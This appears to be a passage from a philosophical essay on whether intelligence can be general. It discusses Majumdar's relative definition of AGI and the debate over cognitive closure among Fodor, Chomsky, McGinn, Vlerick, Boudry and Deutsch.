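Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how likely each one is, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. Generality is then the system's average performance on those tasks within those resource limits. An unrestricted range of tasks includes problems that no program can solve, such as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If someone restricts the range to solvable tasks, whether a system counts as general depends mostly on that restriction.

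Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose the label "general". This is less alarming if the label depends on passing a threshold, since a system near the threshold can lose the label after a small drop in its average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the probability moves to different tasks, the average score changes by at most 0.01.

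Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis arises because their examples assume different budgets. In the chess example, one person has a few minutes at a board. The 747 took thousands of people many years, and they relied on centuries of earlier science. Human intelligence can therefore be narrow for one person on the first budget and very broad for humanity on the second.

The theorems rule out general learning only in the sense of an unbeatable learner, and nobody in these exchanges thinks one exists. They all accept that people can learn a wide range of things with feasible resources, which the theorems don't rule out. Goldfeder and colleagues call the human ability to adapt "incredible" but, unlike Hassabis, confine it to the range of tasks that people evolved to address.

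Hassabis has the better case here, because no early human's survival depended on calculus or aircraft design. These tasks may use abilities that evolved for other purposes, but if that puts them within the range, almost anything people manage to learn would be within it too, and the claim would be nearly true by definition. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize others for similarly circular reasoning, in which they define generality in human terms and then hold up people as the model of it.

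They also say that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. This may be true, but feeling general is not evidence for or against being general. A useful task that machines can learn but people can't, even with plenty of time, would be better evidence against human generality than chess. Protein folding may be an example. Nobody has learned to work out a protein's shape just by studying its sequence, while DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict shapes from known examples. But people built AlphaFold because they recognized that they couldn't do this unaided, so they could perceive this limit.

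## Whether some truths lie beyond human thought

People needed a machine to predict how proteins fold, but some philosophers think other truths are beyond us altogether, a thesis known as *cognitive closure*. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys' minds, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron.

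Closure is a stronger claim than the conclusion of the five premises, so someone could accept the premises and reject closure. A bounded learner may still give some weight to every hypothesis. A closed mind is more like the learner that records only size and colour, and so can never learn that cubes are stable.

### Fodor and Chomsky on structured minds

Fodor (1983) calls a mind *epistemically bounded* if its organization puts significant constraints on what it can believe. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, breaks his argument into steps:

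1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A mind with a built-in structure can entertain only some beliefs.
3. A mind that can entertain only some beliefs can't entertain certain significant truths.
4. So there are significant truths that people can't entertain.

Fodor supports the first step by pointing out that objects with no real structure, such as bricks, don't learn or believe anything. He supports the second with a theory that all our basic concepts are innate, even the concept of a proton, and that we can form new ones only by combining them. Fodor concludes that there is no guarantee we can form the concepts needed for true science. But the lack of a guarantee shows only that step 3 might be true.

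Step 3 is certainly true in one sense. Any language with a finite alphabet has only countably many sentences, but there are uncountably many endless sequences of good and bad breakfasts, so most of these sequences have no complete description. This limit applies to every mind that thinks in finite sentences. Much of what it leaves out is like an endless record of coin tosses, with no rule to discover, whereas Fodor's argument requires truths that would matter to science.

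Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which people can solve in principle, from *mysteries*, which they can't. Heredity was an unsolved problem before the discovery of DNA's structure, but it was never a mystery. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) argues that anyone who accepts modern biology should expect mysteries. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects that our genes likewise make some mental abilities possible and rule out others. Rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept.

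Chomsky thinks that what counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, if at all. He also thinks we should be grateful for our limits, because a mind without constraints would have no abilities. This is close to Mitchell's point that a learner with no bias cannot generalize beyond the examples it has seen. But a learner can prefer some hypotheses to others without excluding any of them.

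### McGinn on consciousness

Neither Fodor nor Chomsky can say for certain which truths humans cannot grasp. McGinn proposes that the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness is one of them.

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how it produces consciousness.
2. Introspection can't reveal P. It shows us our conscious states but not how they depend on the brain.
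3. Perception can't reveal P either. The senses present things as arranged in space, and no spatial property of the brain seems able to explain an experience.
4. Nor can we infer P from what we perceive. To explain physical observations, we introduce concepts of the same general kind, as when we think of molecules as very small objects. We can explain those observations without mentioning consciousness, so we don't need P to explain them.
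5. These are our only ways of forming concepts of the mind and brain, so we are closed to P.

McGinn also argues that even if we could explain our own consciousness, we could not explain consciousness in general. A complete theory of how brains produce experiences would explain what a bat experiences when it locates an insect by echo. To understand the theory, we would need a concept of that experience, which he thinks only a creature that has such experiences can form.

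On this view, P need not be complicated. Kuhn writes in *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)* that McGinn now argues that consciousness is a simpler product of evolution than language, although we find language easier to explain. McGinn calls our difficulty with consciousness a blind spot. Something simple can be hard for us to explain, since what a learner finds hard depends on its bias as well as on the subject. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help. McGinn says that descendants with much larger brains would still be baffled if they formed concepts as we do.

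Step 4 is the weakest part of the main argument because it covers only physical observations. Researchers can also ask people what they are experiencing while measuring their brain activity. Explaining both kinds of data together might require concepts that neither kind would require alone. McGinn could reply that this would tell us only which brain states go with which experiences, without giving us an understanding of why, but his case then depends on what counts as understanding.

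McGinn's own example of John Locke is a reason for caution. Locke thought the true science of matter was permanently beyond us because our ideas of matter depend so heavily on our senses. McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong about this.

### Different ways to represent the same thing

Vlerick rejects Fodor's third step for confusing a representation with what it represents. An English speaker and a French speaker can use different sentences to describe the same cat on a mat. A mind that can't use one kind of representation may therefore still be able to represent the same thing with another.

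He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses numerical coordinates, while the other divides space into frames and each frame into smaller frames. On a line from 0 to 1, the first might describe a point as 0.7. The second would say "right half, then left half of that, then right half of that", which places the point between 0.625 and 0.75, and it could keep dividing to reach any precision. The two might not understand each other's methods, but each can describe any location the other can.

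This shows that Fodor's conclusion doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, which is all Vlerick claims. It doesn't show that every limited set of concepts can get round its limits. "Green" and "grue" are like the two ways of locating a point, because a speaker of either language who knows when each stone was examined can translate into the other. But no combination of size and colour will express shape. The question is whether human concepts resemble the first case or the second, and we can't answer it just from the fact that they have limits.

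### Minds with tools

Vlerick's second objection is that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn judge what people can know by what the mind can do unaided. McGinn once compared our mental limits to our inability to fly. Vlerick answers that people can fly in aeroplanes. Likewise, a ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve problems that the same child couldn't solve mentally.

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes several aids to human understanding. Instruments turn things we can't sense, such as ultraviolet light and gravitational waves, into something we can. Writing stores more than anyone can remember, and mathematical models and computers let us study systems as complicated as the climate. People also extend each other's minds. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

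In one thought experiment, aliens visit the Earth 40,000 years ago and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time, because human brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. Human biology has changed little since then, but physicists now have a theory of curved space-time. The example shows how unreliable such predictions can be, but it covers only a truth that people did reach. If closure had kept people from reaching other truths, we could not list them.

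Boudry and colleagues mainly claim that these aids combine in an open-ended way. Ten tools have 1,023 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Anyone who calls a question a permanent mystery should therefore show that no combination of tools, including future ones, would help. They suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, with rigid limits, while people with tools are more like universal computers.

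Chomsky gives a good answer to arguments of this type when he replies to the physicist David Deutsch that infinite is not the same as limitless. There are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is in Greek. Similarly, someone with an endless supply of 4-cent and 6-cent stamps can make infinitely many totals but never an odd one. So an enormous number of combinations doesn't show that they cover everything.

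Wolpert (2022) argues that human language is so limited that our thinking remains limited even with its help. He also asks whether mathematics has the same problem, since people formulate it in human language. If so, the tools we use to extend our thinking would share some of its limits.

Boudry and colleagues could reply that people also invent tools that work in new ways, just as adding one 3-cent stamp would make odd totals possible. In Vlerick's example, Kant thought that people could conceive of space and time only as absolute and separate, but Einstein used mathematics to replace that picture. This reply makes closure harder to prove but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows whether people could invent every tool they would need. Boudry and colleagues accept that some areas of reality may never be fully represented. They expect progress to become slower and more expensive, and think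 it unlikely to stop suddenly.

### Having a theory and finding it intuitive

A theory can be true and useful even if nobody can picture what it describes. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. We can't imagine its shape, but we can work out how many corners and edges it has. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8, and the number doubles with each dimension, so a tesseract has 16. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

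Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish four situations that people might be in:

| Can we have the true theory? | Do we find a theory intuitive? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | Germs cause disease |
| Yes | No | Quantum superposition |
| No | Yes, but a false one | Theories of consciousness that McGinn thinks only seem to solve the problem |
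| No | No | A dog and the properties of electrons |

They accuse McGinn of overlooking the second row. He describes how bewildering the link between mind and brain seems, then concludes that we can't have a true theory of it. Their test case is quantum mechanics, where they say a particle in a superposition can be in two places at once. That idea may never seem natural to anyone, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave, and its predictions are extremely accurate.

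Intuition can also improve. Boudry and colleagues point out that experienced physicists often sense that an answer is wrong before they calculate it, partly because they have learned to compare quantum states with ordinary waves. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

This criticism works against part of McGinn's argument. In step 3, he asks readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would make consciousness less mysterious, and expects them to fail. Their failure may show only what people find intuitive. But step 4 is about which concepts we can form, so it needs a separate answer.

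Chomsky would also question whether a theory that merely works is enough. Galileo and his successors thought they understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that did the same thing through parts pushing on each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Chomsky says scientists in response stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

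Chomsky may be right about what science gave up, but the example doesn't support closure in the strict sense. Newton could state his law and test it, so the law was not beyond human thought, even if something about gravity remained unexplained. To make gravity an example of closure, Chomsky would have to show that it involves a further truth no human theory could express. Einstein later explained gravity as the curvature of space-time, which is a reason to doubt that Newton had reached the limit of human thought.

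### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch defends the opposite extreme in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He says people are *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

Deutsch argues that if we only lack speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Our brains are already universal in the computing sense, so they can do any kind of calculation. He says that proposing a difference in kind, which no machine could make up for, amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, and is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

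The second part of this argument doesn't work against McGinn, who thinks consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation that a mind unlike ours might find easily. The fact that people can't explain something doesn't imply that nothing can. Deutsch needs a reason to think that any explanation available to another mind is also available to us.

Being able to carry out any computation doesn't guarantee that people can understand every truth. A person with enough paper and time could simulate an alien's brain step by step and still might not understand its thoughts. One commenter on a page about Deutsch says that a young child could learn all the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for.

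So Deutsch also has to say how people come up with explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says they guess and then criticize their guesses. According to *Book Review*, a summary of his book, he considers an explanation good if it accounts for the observations and is hard to vary. This standard helps people choose between guesses, but it doesn't produce the guesses. If a learner can propose only the 16 rules about size and colour, it may eliminate all 16 through criticism without thinking of shape. The learner might realize that something was missing, for example if two small blue blocks behaved differently, but it would not know what.

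Fodor similarly argues that even if simple computing elements could be assembled into any mental structure, it wouldn't follow that learning from experience could assemble them into any such structure.

### Cannot represent and would never find

Fodor's version of closure is about missing concepts. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) points out that a mind might fail to reach a truth for other reasons, including limits on its abduction (reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them). A truth that people can't represent is therefore different from one they could represent but would never think of.

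Suppose that people generated theories by rolling dice to choose each character from a set of 30. They could in principle produce any text of 1,000 characters. If a theory's predictions followed by mechanical rules, they could also test it without finding it intuitive. They could therefore represent any theory of this kind and length. But there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ such texts, so they would almost certainly never find the right one by chance.

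This is the best case for Deutsch, and it covers much of science. It might not cover McGinn's P, if understanding P requires a concept that no text can convey, such as the concept of a bat's experience. It is unclear whether any explanation depends on such a concept.

New notation can make a theory much easier to find. If better symbols let people write the same theory in ten characters, a computer would have only about 590 trillion texts to check, and at a billion per second it would finish in less than a week. Mathematics and science have probably helped people in a similar way, by giving them short expressions for ideas that once took long explanations.

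But no notation can make every theory short, just as none of the gemologists' codes could shorten every record of emeralds. A person with pencil, paper and a library can reach hypotheses that an unaided person can't, but still reaches some much sooner than others. The same is true of a scientific community. If we count its members and instruments as one learner with a fixed way of turning observations into predictions, Belot's results apply to it too. New tools may then keep improving it without ever making it the best possible learner.

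People who have failed to explain something for centuries can't easily tell whether they lack a concept that they could never form or whether the right theory is just very long in every notation they have tried. The long failure to explain consciousness is therefore only weak evidence that the explanation is beyond human thought.
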